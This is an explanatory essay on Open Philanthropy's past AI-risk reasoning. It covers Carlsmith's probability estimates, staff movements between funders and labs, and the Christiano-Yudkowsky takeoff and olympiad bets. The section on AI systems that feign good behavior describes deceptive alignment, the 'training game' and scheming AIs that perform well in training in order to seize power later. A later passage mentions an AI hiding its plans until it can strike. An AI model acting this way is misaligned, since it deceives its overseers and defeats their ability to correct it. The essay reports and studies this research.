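In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's name for making almost anything look unlikely by listing many stages that must all happen, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

Estimating each stage in isolation can make the total too low. Suppose a disaster requires three separate failures, and their chances depend only on whether people are careful or careless, which are equally likely. Each failure has a 10% chance if people are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless. That makes each failure's overall chance 50%, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.1³ (0.1%) and 0.9³ (72.9%). Once the first failure has happened, people are probably careless, so the second has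 an 82% chance, and after both, the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer.

Multiplying the probabilities is therefore sound as long as each one takes full account of the earlier premises. Carlsmith defined his probabilities that way and seems to have tried to apply the definition. He wrote, for example, that the chance of the fourth premise "goes up a lot" once the second and third are true. Whether he raised it enough is a matter of judgment.

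He had also anticipated the objection in the report itself, where he cited Yudkowsky for it. He warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, and that they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. He added that a disaster could happen even if some premises were false. As a check, he restated the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak, as he acknowledged, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to make his figures agree.

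Rob Bensinger of MIRI had raised the fallacy in the 2021 forum discussion as a possible explanation of why his own estimate was so much higher. Another reader thought that Bostrom's best work came from repeatedly examining a single simple argument, and could not recall him ever assigning probabilities to six steps. Carlsmith answered that his aim was humbler. Many people already took this argument seriously and were devoting a lot of resources to it, and he wanted them to be able to say which part they disagreed with. For example, a reader who doubles both of the 40% figures gets a total of about 21% and knows which two claims to defend. He added that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much has to be true.

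Other readers were divided. One said that good forecasters often break a question into stages, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Another agreed that the argument requires several things to happen, but recommended looking for a common cause that would make them happen together, such as the careless people in the example above.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a different complaint, that Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when he should have asked how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer likened this to an objection by Soares, who thought it might be more natural to list the different ways things could go wrong than the steps that must all occur for a catastrophe. The choice matters because the same bias can work in reverse. Someone who lists six things that must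 go right and gives each a moderate probability will conclude that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

Yudkowsky identified a real danger, but the number of stages does not by itself show that 5% was too low. To show that, a critic has to say which premise deserved a higher probability, or describe a likely route to disaster that the premises leave out. Carlsmith asked for such routes in 2021 and said he had not yet heard of any that might account for most of the risk. But his own allowance for them may have been too small. He told Bensinger that he didn't think they made up more than about half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, but his published adjustment raised the 5% estimate only to 6% or 7%.

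### AI systems that feign good behavior

Bostrom's treacherous turn concerned a superintelligent AI, but he had said little about how modern training methods might produce one that behaves this way. With MIRI's support, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) offered an answer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. They called such a program a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its makers intended.

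"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an AI that learns to find the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its behavior in those mazes. If the next maze has blue doors and other red objects, an AI that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Carlsmith said this paper was the main inspiration for part of his 2021 case that AI goals are hard to control.

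Hubinger and his colleagues worried most about what they called deceptive alignment, in which an AI understands what its trainers reward and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. They were also revising an older idea from the same circle, "optimization daemons", which had a page on Arbital, the site that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations. They considered that term misleading because it had come out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the programs sound too much like people. They thanked Christiano and Shulman for feedback.

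Open Philanthropy's staff then developed the subject further. In 2021 Cotra used the word "schemers" for AI systems of this kind. In 2022 she argued in an essay that, without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI would probably lead to AI takeover. She imagined a company that trains one model on many tasks and rewards it when human judges approve of the results. The judges sometimes make mistakes, so a model that understands them well can score higher by exploiting those mistakes than by always being honest. She called this "playing the training game". Such a model might behave well while people controlled its rewards, and then take that control for itself.

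Hubinger's paper and Christiano's essay both came out three years before Cotra's, and Carlsmith later listed all three among the few public discussions of the problem. The dates don't show how much Cotra took from either. Her clearest contribution was to describe a particular training method, close to what companies were already doing, and explain how it could lead to a takeover.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) took several terms from Cotra, including "schemers", and assumed roughly the kind of training she described. He avoided the term "deceptive alignment", which he thought people used for several things. His schemer is an AI that tries to do well in training so that it, or other AI systems, can gain power later. It has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens beyond the period over which training rewards it, and expect good performance to bring power. He called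 scheming a specific case of the treacherous turn and named Hubinger's work as the most notable earlier treatment.

His main argument is about how many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals gives an AI reason to do well, while far fewer would make it do well without an ulterior motive. Training might therefore easily produce a schemer. He gave a short version of this argument in his 2021 report, where he thanked Shulman for discussing it and quoted Christiano making a similar point. He seems to have developed it more from conversation and Christiano's writing than from Bostrom's book.

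Carlsmith also gave reasons to think scheming less likely. Training could keep changing an AI's goals even if it schemed to protect them. Katja Grace, whose study of algorithms for MIRI had played a small part in Cotra's forecast, suggested that if a schemer behaves the same whatever its final goal is, nothing in training holds that goal in place, so that goal may drift. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could make an AI perform worse than an honest one.

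He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation, and given standard training on long, realistic tasks. He said he was "just pulling a number from my gut", and this time he did not multiply probabilities for separate stages.

### What the funder's staff changed

Carlsmith described his 2021 report as one version of a "core argument" that had long driven concern about AI takeover. Open Philanthropy's staff mainly formalized that argument. They turned Bostrom's chain of claims into premises with definitions, a date and probabilities. They also described a plausible training process that could lead to the treacherous turn and listed conditions for it. Their original contributions were smaller but still useful, and included Cotra's account of the training game and Carlsmith's narrower standard of safety.

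Other writers then used the formal version as their starting point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restated all six premises with short labels such as "Incentives" and "Disempowerment", but dropped the condition that the earlier premises are true. This makes the premises easier to discuss separately, but anyone multiplying their probabilities would need to restore the condition.

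Carlsmith did not assume a sudden takeoff or a single all-powerful AI, so people who found those ideas far-fetched could still accept his argument. But a slower takeoff gives people time to notice and correct smaller failures, and he cited this among his reasons for doubting that trillion-dollar damage would grow into the loss of all human power. Leaving out these parts of the older argument therefore explains some of the gap between his 5% estimate and MIRI's much darker view.

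## Careers and advisers: whose research counts as the funder's

Cotra and Carlsmith both said that the conclusions in their reports were their own, but they wrote the reports while working for Open Philanthropy. Both have since left, as have the three other people best known for writing about AI there. Some of their colleagues had come from MIRI or FHI. To trace an idea between these groups, we need to know who worked where and when, and which writing to count as the funder's.

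### Arrivals from MIRI and FHI

The most senior arrival was Luke Muehlhauser. He announced on 6 May 2015, in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, that he was leaving MIRI for a research position at GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy was still part of. He started on 1 June, and Nate Soares replaced him as MIRI's director. In the *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser promised MIRI's supporters that he would go on helping it "both financially and as a close advisor". So a member of the funder's staff intended to give MIRI money and advice before the funder had made AI a priority. His work was at first much broader than AI, and included animal consciousness and forecasting. He later led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's page about him.

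In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years for general support. As the grant's investigator, Nick Beckstead, who came from FHI, examined the case for making it. He had argued for the importance of existential risk since at least 2010, so MIRI did not have to persuade him that the subject mattered, but this does not show whether he shared its views on AI.

Daniel Dewey, who had also worked at FHI, surveyed the field on contract in 2015. By March 2017 he was investigating grants himself, including $25,000 for Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, an award for clear explanations. Lukas Finnveden later took the same path, from research scholar at FHI to research fellow at Open Philanthropy, according to Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden*.

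These moves gave the earlier thinkers' ideas a way into the funder, but the ideas may have reached it anyway. Karnofsky was already convinced that the alignment problem was a real risk when Muehlhauser arrived. His change of mind is at least as likely to have made such a hire attractive as the hire is to have changed anyone's mind. Beckstead is more likely to have brought about a change, because he had been arguing with Karnofsky for years before joining the staff.

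More recent recruits have come from a wider field. Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel* records Mendel's move from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in November 2024. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that aims to speed up scientific and technological progress, arrived in July 2026 to oversee work on American AI policy. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) acknowledges that Coefficient Giving was an early supporter of the think tank. The funder had therefore partly paid for the development of any ideas he brought with him.

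### Advisers with other jobs

Advisers are harder to place than employees because they usually have another job and seldom announce when they start or stop advising. Carl Shulman held posts at MIRI and FHI and also advised Open Philanthropy. He contributed to important texts on both sides, including Yudkowsky's 2012 reply on tool AI and Carlsmith's report. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky singled out Shulman's reasoning for praise, saying that he found him broadly knowledgeable and thought he read the literature as critically as GiveWell did. Karnofsky had once complained that people in Shulman's circle did not investigate their claims deeply.

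The other advisers were closer to universities and AI companies. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the three friends behind Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, worked at Google Brain or Stanford at the time. Paul Christiano had closer ties to the earlier thinkers. In 2012 he was planning a paper on AI risk with Muehlhauser, Shulman and Beckstead, and all four later worked for or advised the funder. By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit.

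That month Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The advisers' opinions were also part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organization that was openly trying to build transformative AI, employed leading researchers and was advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, largely because of what its technical advisers believed, and it discussed the grant with the advisers before deciding. It did not name them. If they included Amodei and Christiano, both men were helping to assess their own employer. OpenAI had first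 asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

Ideas could travel in several directions through these connections. Open Philanthropy expected Karnofsky to argue for alignment research at OpenAI, and hoped to put the company in closer touch with groups such as FHI. It also hoped to learn more about AI research. One of only three sources it listed for the $30 million grant was "Should AI Be Open?", a post on Scott Alexander's earlier rationalist blog, Slate Star Codex. The post addressed the question on which Open Philanthropy had originally disagreed with OpenAI, which had emphasized distributing AI widely. A single listed source is slight evidence that ideas also travelled from the rationalist community to Open Philanthropy.

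From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, explaining that some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to report their relationships internally under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. A later grant page that mentions no friendships is therefore not evidence that there were none.

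Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* suggests that such connections were ordinary. It says many staff are active in, or personally close to, organizations and communities that benefit from its grants. Grant investigators must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team may then ask for an independent reviewer or require the investigator to step aside. These rules protect individual decisions from favoritism but do little about opinions shared by a whole circle of friends.

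### Where the authors went

Karnofsky helped run the organization until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie, a think tank on international affairs. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) said he was leaving because he no longer did much grantmaking and did not want people to be confused about this, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. His wife, Daniela Amodei, runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Karnofsky stayed on the funder's board for the time being.

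Karnofsky's own account does not explain how the donors came to care about AI, but a reply to his announcement helps to. The reply is evidently by Dustin Moskovitz, since it refers to "Cari and I". He thought their giving would have looked very different without Karnofsky, particularly on farm animals and AI, which he thought other advisers probably would not have mentioned. Karnofsky had first heard about AI risk from the people around Overcoming Bias. The subject therefore seems to have reached the donors mainly through Karnofsky, although Moskovitz was writing a farewell and had good reason to be generous.

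Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company had not announced the hire when a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025). He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about the protections the company should have in place as its models become more capable.

Cotra joined the funder as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra*. She led its technical AI safety program in 2024, worked on its AI giving strategy in 2025, and is now at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, where she assesses the risk that people will lose control of them (METR, *Ajeya Cotra*). Tom Davidson joined Open Philanthropy in January 2020, then moved to the British government's AI Security Institute and later to Forethought, a research organization concerned with the arrival of very powerful AI. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists articles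 by him up to October 2026. He is also on the board of Epoch. Finnveden is a research analyst at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he joined the funder full-time at the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that produced most of the funder's long reports on AI. His last day was 31 October 2025. He was due to start at Anthropic two weeks later, helping to write the document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave.

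None of the five went to MIRI, and two, Karnofsky and Carlsmith, went to Anthropic, which is building the technology MIRI wants to halt. Taking a job there does not show that they agreed with the company. Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He joined because he thought he might do more good inside the company. He also worried that working there might change his views, since people absorb a good deal from those around them, and was glad to have published his main opinions beforehand. Readers can compare his later views with those opinions, but most of the people who moved between MIRI, FHI and the funder left no such record.

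### Deciding what to count

Yudkowsky cites Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as evidence of what Open Philanthropy believed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he says people object that the reports were not official views, and answers that the views that matter are those that controlled money and publicity. A researcher who replied thought it reasonable to ascribe beliefs to the organization as a whole, though doing so lost a lot of detail.

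The confusion began with the purpose of the research. Carlsmith says his team was supposed to investigate and document the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team wanted to set out the funder's views on AI so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff or advisers could follow them, and either come to share them or show where they were wrong. Its model was GiveWell's published analyses of malaria nets. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying individuals to give their own conclusions, partly to explain its own reasoning.

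Four facts about a piece of writing help to decide whether it belongs to the funder.

- **The author's employer.** This is usually the best guide, but people also write in their own time. Carlsmith did most of the writing on his website outside his work for Open Philanthropy, which was accommodating about the energy it took.
- **Who paid.** It matters what the money was for. If general support turned a grantee's papers into the funder's research, MIRI's own papers would count from the date of its grants, and it would make no sense to ask which of the two had influenced the other. Paying for one particular piece of work is a much closer connection.
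- **The reviewers.** Comments alone do not transfer ownership. Soares commented on Carlsmith's 2021 report, and nobody thinks of it as MIRI's. Review matters more when the reviewer can prevent publication.
- **Any disclaimer.** A disclaimer tells readers that the organization has not endorsed a conclusion. The organization may still have commissioned the work, and its staff may still act on it.

Cotra's 2020 draft clearly counts as the funder's research. The funder employed her, and one of its advisers reviewed the draft. Carlsmith put it first when he listed what his team's efforts had produced. Cotra did warn, however, that the conclusions were not yet the institution's.

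Dewey's survey is almost as clearly the funder's, although he was a contractor when he began it. Open Philanthropy asked for it to help decide whether to take up the cause. But Dewey had learned much of what he knew about the field among the earlier thinkers, so counting the survey as the funder's doesn't settle where its contents came from.

Karnofsky's work at Carnegie is harder to classify. By his own account, he was continuing work he had done for more than a year, mostly at Open Philanthropy. He wanted AI developers to look for early signs of dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to having protections ready, or to pause until they did. According to a Harvard profile, he wrote at Carnegie about the principles behind such commitments, including Responsible Scaling Policies. He was no longer on the funder's staff, though he sat on its board. The papers are best counted as his own,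 written at Carnegie, though the funder can fairly claim to have supported the earlier thinking. He then joined a company that had such a policy and worked on it, so he pursued much the same idea at three organizations in about two years.

A report on how a small group might use AI to seize power could plausibly be credited to either Forethought or Open Philanthropy. Forethought published it in April 2025, with Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar as authors, and lists Finnveden as an affiliate who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith includes the report among his team's achievements. Forethought told donors, in *Forethought has room for more funding*, that Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed Forethought, but that is no reason to credit the funder with everything Forethought publishes. The better reason to credit the funder with this report is that one of the authors was on its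 staff. The report is joint work, and anyone who counts influential reports by institution should be careful not to count it twice.

Some writing comes out after its author has left the funder. On 12 November 2025, Carlsmith published a long essay about how human-like the motivations of a safe AI need to be. He had left Open Philanthropy twelve days earlier and was due to start at Anthropic a few days later. It makes more sense to classify the essay by when he did the work than by his employer on the publication date, because he had no employer that day and probably wrote much of the essay while still at the funder. The same applies to his series on how to solve the alignment problem, which he had nearly finished when he left. There is less reason to credit the funder with his later essays. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs the company's approval to write about his work there,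 but can otherwise publish freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

Open Philanthropy paid for Steinhardt's forecasts of AI progress without making a grant to him, so someone searching its grants for his name would not find the connection. The payment shows that the funder wanted the forecasts, but it is weak evidence that anyone there agreed with them and is not enough on its own to make them the funder's research.

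### A view older than the job

While still at Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that his "inside view" since 2010, well before he worked there, had been that building superintelligence in circumstances much like today's would probably kill everyone or leave them with almost no power. An inside view is what someone concludes from their own reasoning. His overall view, which also took account of other people's opinions and how comparable cases had turned out, was more agnostic and had not always reached "probably".

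In 2010 Muehlhauser was not yet MIRI's director, and he joined GiveWell five years later. If he remembers the date correctly, he cannot have adopted the belief to please either employer. He did not say who or what had convinced him. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are the obvious candidates, since they had been publishing similar warnings for years, but the date alone does not show that they influenced him. He also insisted that this was his personal view and that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view.

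Muehlhauser's colleagues almost certainly heard such opinions, but they did not simply adopt them. In 2016, a year after he arrived, Karnofsky still thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall. Carlsmith's initial estimate in 2021 was about 5%. Muehlhauser himself kept two estimates, and outsiders cannot tell which one guided his grants. This matters for Yudkowsky's challenge, in which he asked whether anyone more pessimistic than the funder's published reports had real power over its money before ChatGPT. Muehlhauser is a natural candidate because he came to direct a large area of its AI grantmaking, but he would count only if he had that authority before ChatGPT and gave weight to his inside view when he used it.

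By April 2026, Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith, Davidson and Finnveden had all left the funder, as someone who knew its AI researchers well pointed out during a public argument about who speaks for it. Cotra, who wrote the funder's best-known forecast, now works at METR. Their reports remain good evidence of what influential people at Open Philanthropy thought at the time, but are much poorer evidence of what Coefficient Giving's staff think now.

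## Stated probabilities and recorded debates: how far the two sides agreed

Staff at both Open Philanthropy and MIRI estimated how soon very powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. If Open Philanthropy had just adopted MIRI's views, these estimates should roughly match. They need careful comparison, because people were often giving dates for different events. Karnofsky and Cotra forecast transformative AI, which need not harm anybody, while Yudkowsky usually talks about AI that kills everyone.

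### When powerful AI would arrive

| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Eight FHI staff, 2017 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Medians of 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079 |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | AI kills everyone | Even odds by 1 January 2030, in a bet |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median of about 2050 |
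| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, two in three by 2100 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median of about 2040 |
| Yudkowsky, December 2022 | AI kills everyone | A child conceived then may have a "fair chance" of reaching kindergarten, in about 2028 |
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | Over 50% by about 2031 |

Karnofsky's figure for the chance of transformative AI by 2036 did not change between 2016 and 2021. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he quoted his 2021 forecast, which said that he could sympathize with someone who put the chance at 40% or 50%, but would have a hard time seeing where anyone above 50% was coming from. Four years later, when he worked at Anthropic, he himself put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 above 50%. Cotra also moved toward earlier dates. Scott Alexander, writing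 for Astral Codex Ten in 2026, thought her median was probably earlier than 2040 by then, but he cited no figure.

The FHI medians come from an exercise that Toby Ord ran in 2017. Each participant drew a curve showing the chance of AGI by each future date, without seeing the others' curves. Ord published the medians in 2025 to answer Yudkowsky, who had accused "Oxford EAs" (effective altruists at Oxford) of expecting AI too late. The middle value was 2034, which was also Ord's own, and leaving out any one participant does not change it. Bostrom did not take part. FHI's typical forecaster in 2017 expected AGI about 16 years before the date that Cotra later gave for transformative AI, so she evidently did not copy her date from Bostrom's institute.

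Another participant in that discussion recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers had argued for five-year timelines in 2017, and that close advisers to the funder's staff expected AI in 10 to 20 years. These views may also be connected to the growing concern at MIRI that year. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that roughly two people who worked closely with the funder gave a confidential talk in 2018. The speakers took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so openly would draw others into AI without making them worry about the danger. If these recollections are right, the funder's published estimates put AI later than some of the people it listened to expected.

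Yudkowsky's own estimates are harder to establish. He said at the time that his 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan was not very serious, and his remark about kindergarten was also partly a joke. A commenter argued that Yudkowsky should not escape scrutiny by making predictions only as jokes, and took the two statements together to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. For comparison, the commenter guessed that Cotra in 2020 would have given about 2056 for an AI able to kill all humans and run the economy by itself, which would put the two more than 25 years apart. Yudkowsky objected that he had actually told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her date was too late.

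Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's statements implied short timelines but were vague and hard to interpret. They are vague enough that we can tell he expected AI sooner than the funder's published forecasts implied, but not exactly how much sooner. The funder's people have since moved towards his view, mostly after ChatGPT and its successors appeared. Everyone could see those systems, so this later agreement is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

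### A survey of the risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk about how bad they expected things to get. He had been arguing on the EA Forum about an analysis that he thought underestimated the probability of some of the dangers. He sent two questions to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives of OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to pass them on. About 117 people received the survey and 44 (38%) answered. None of the respondents said they worked at DeepMind.

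Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, either because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety (the first question) or because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended (the second). In the discussion under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Bensinger gave the results for people who named an employer.

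| Respondents | Too little safety research: mean / median | AI not doing what was intended: mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% / 80% | 80% / 70% |
| Other named employers (22 people) | 19% / 10% | 28% / 26% |
| Everyone (44 people) | 30% / 20% | 40% / 30% |

MIRI's staff were much more pessimistic than the rest. The second row combines Open Philanthropy's staff with people from OpenAI, FHI and Berkeley, so it doesn't show Open Philanthropy's own average. FHI's answers are easier to pick out. At least four of its people put both probabilities at or very near 10%, and a fifth gave 10% and 15%, though one of its technical researchers gave 20% and 40%. Ord had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% in his book *The Precipice*. So Yudkowsky's MIRI and Bostrom's FHI, which had done the most to warn about AI risk, disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was.

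Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley center would give more than a 10% chance to a disaster caused by unsolved technical problems. Only 11 of the 19 people he counted did so. He thought views might have shifted since 2017, but admitted that the result cast doubt on his prediction.

The sample is so small that if one of the five MIRI respondents had answered 50 percentage points lower, MIRI's mean would have fallen by 10 points. Across the whole survey, answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 96%. Respondents also read the questions differently. One answered 50% to the second question but said that a narrower reading, which left out futures where advanced AI never arrives, would lower the answer to about 15%. Respondents knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI, and some may have seen his argument on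 the forum.

For an earlier study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) questioned 135 researchers at a wider range of organizations in August 2020 and got 75 replies. The mean estimate of existential catastrophe from AI was 23% and the median 10%, even though their definition also covered people misusing AI. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer was from MIRI. If MIRI's share had been that small among the people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, that group's mean answer to his second question would have been about 29% instead of 37%. MIRI's presence therefore explains part of the difference. The answer format may explain some of the rest, since Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities with many more choices below 10% than above 90%, while Bensinger let people write in any number.

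### Gradual or abrupt

A series of conversations that autumn showed more clearly why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic. He talked first with Richard Ngo, then with Paul Christiano, and Cotra joined on 20 September. Only Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, though Christiano had advised it.

The conversation with Ngo revisited part of the 2012 dispute over tool AI. Ngo hoped that AI could help with alignment research before it was capable of pursuing dangerous goals of its own. Yudkowsky doubted that any AI clever enough to give that help would be safe.

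Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* calls the two positions gradualism and catastrophism. Christiano had predicted in a 2018 essay that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even his gradual takeoff would have been far faster than the normal 3% or 4%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

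Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that can do nearly as much. If one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have got there first. He imagined AI doubling the pace of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. Investors would spend trillions of dollars looking for improvements along the way, which would leave few large ones to stumble on.

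Yudkowsky answered that a nearly finished technology often has almost no effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, he said, but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. He also gave the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons in the chain reaction is a fixed multiple of the last. Over 10,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons about 22,000-fold, while a multiple of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in design can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that explodes, and he thought AI that improves AI might behave the same way. He also thought that an AI would wait if it could hide 95% of its plans and strike if it could hide all of them.

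Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies would try to make every version of their systems useful. Yudkowsky granted that evolution and engineering differ, but thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and asking everyone else to disprove it. The chimpanzee example shows that abrupt jumps are possible, but it is a single case, and evolution was under no commercial pressure.

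Both men gave some ground. Yudkowsky accepted that the path to AGI might run through an already profitable and competitive industry, though he still expected everyone to die. He said that AI-driven growth of 10% a year would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers kept AI from speeding up research as a whole. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for research and then one day started. He mainly changed his mind about what Yudkowsky believed. He now saw that Yudkowsky thought a company could come from nowhere and end the world with AI, but did not expect one to earn a fortune that way, because regulation would get in the way.

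Christiano and Yudkowsky expected much the same things until shortly before the end, which made their disagreement very hard to test. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky still claimed events kept proving him right, and offered to bet on any question Yudkowsky chose.

Christiano's side of this argument was as old as Yudkowsky's. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* opens with a 2008 debate that thousands of readers followed, in which Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that AI would arrive gradually, as the industrial revolution had. Yudkowsky saw the resemblance too, and said that Christiano's essay might have come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's arguments. Several years before GiveWell Labs existed, a reader of Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote, could have learned both to worry about AI and to doubt Yudkowsky's account of takeoff.

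### The olympiad forecast

In the comments on the published conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question on which they could state different probabilities. It was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano then checked old contest papers and found that solving four of the six problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He raised his estimate to 8%, but gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

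In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano also said how much credit the winner deserved. He measured it in bits, where one bit doubles the weight a reader gives one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky had given a 16% probability to an AI winning gold and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano accepted that a reader might reasonably update less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

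Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. One reader of Christiano's post thought this did not yet meet the formal terms, but called it close to a win for Yudkowsky.

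Christiano had worried that AI would have four chances at the IMO between 2022 and 2025 and might win in a year when the problems suited it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) suggests that this is roughly what happened. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the pace of progress than the headlines suggested.

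The bet is even weaker evidence about abrupt takeoff. A person can expect AI to get good at mathematics quickly and still expect it to improve in steady steps. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and thought that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano had said he would take a gold medal as a sign that transformative AI might come sooner, perhaps raising his probability for 2040 from 25% to 40%, but he had not said he would give up his view of takeoff.

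### Disagreement among the funder's staff

Comparing Open Philanthropy's number with MIRI's assumes that each organisation had a single one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who knew something of Open Philanthropy's thinking beyond its publications, was willing to attribute to it, as of 2020, a median estimate of about 30 years until AI and about a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin". But he said that this left out a great deal of detail.

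In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he thought most people at Open Philanthropy who worked on grants motivated by AI risk had put the chance of AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did in 2021. He recalled finding Carlsmith's low figure silly at the time. He also said that many staff had put the risk above 10% and expected AI within 30 years. This is one person's recollection, he admitted that he had not given evidence for all his claims, and it does not establish whether these opinions guided the grants.

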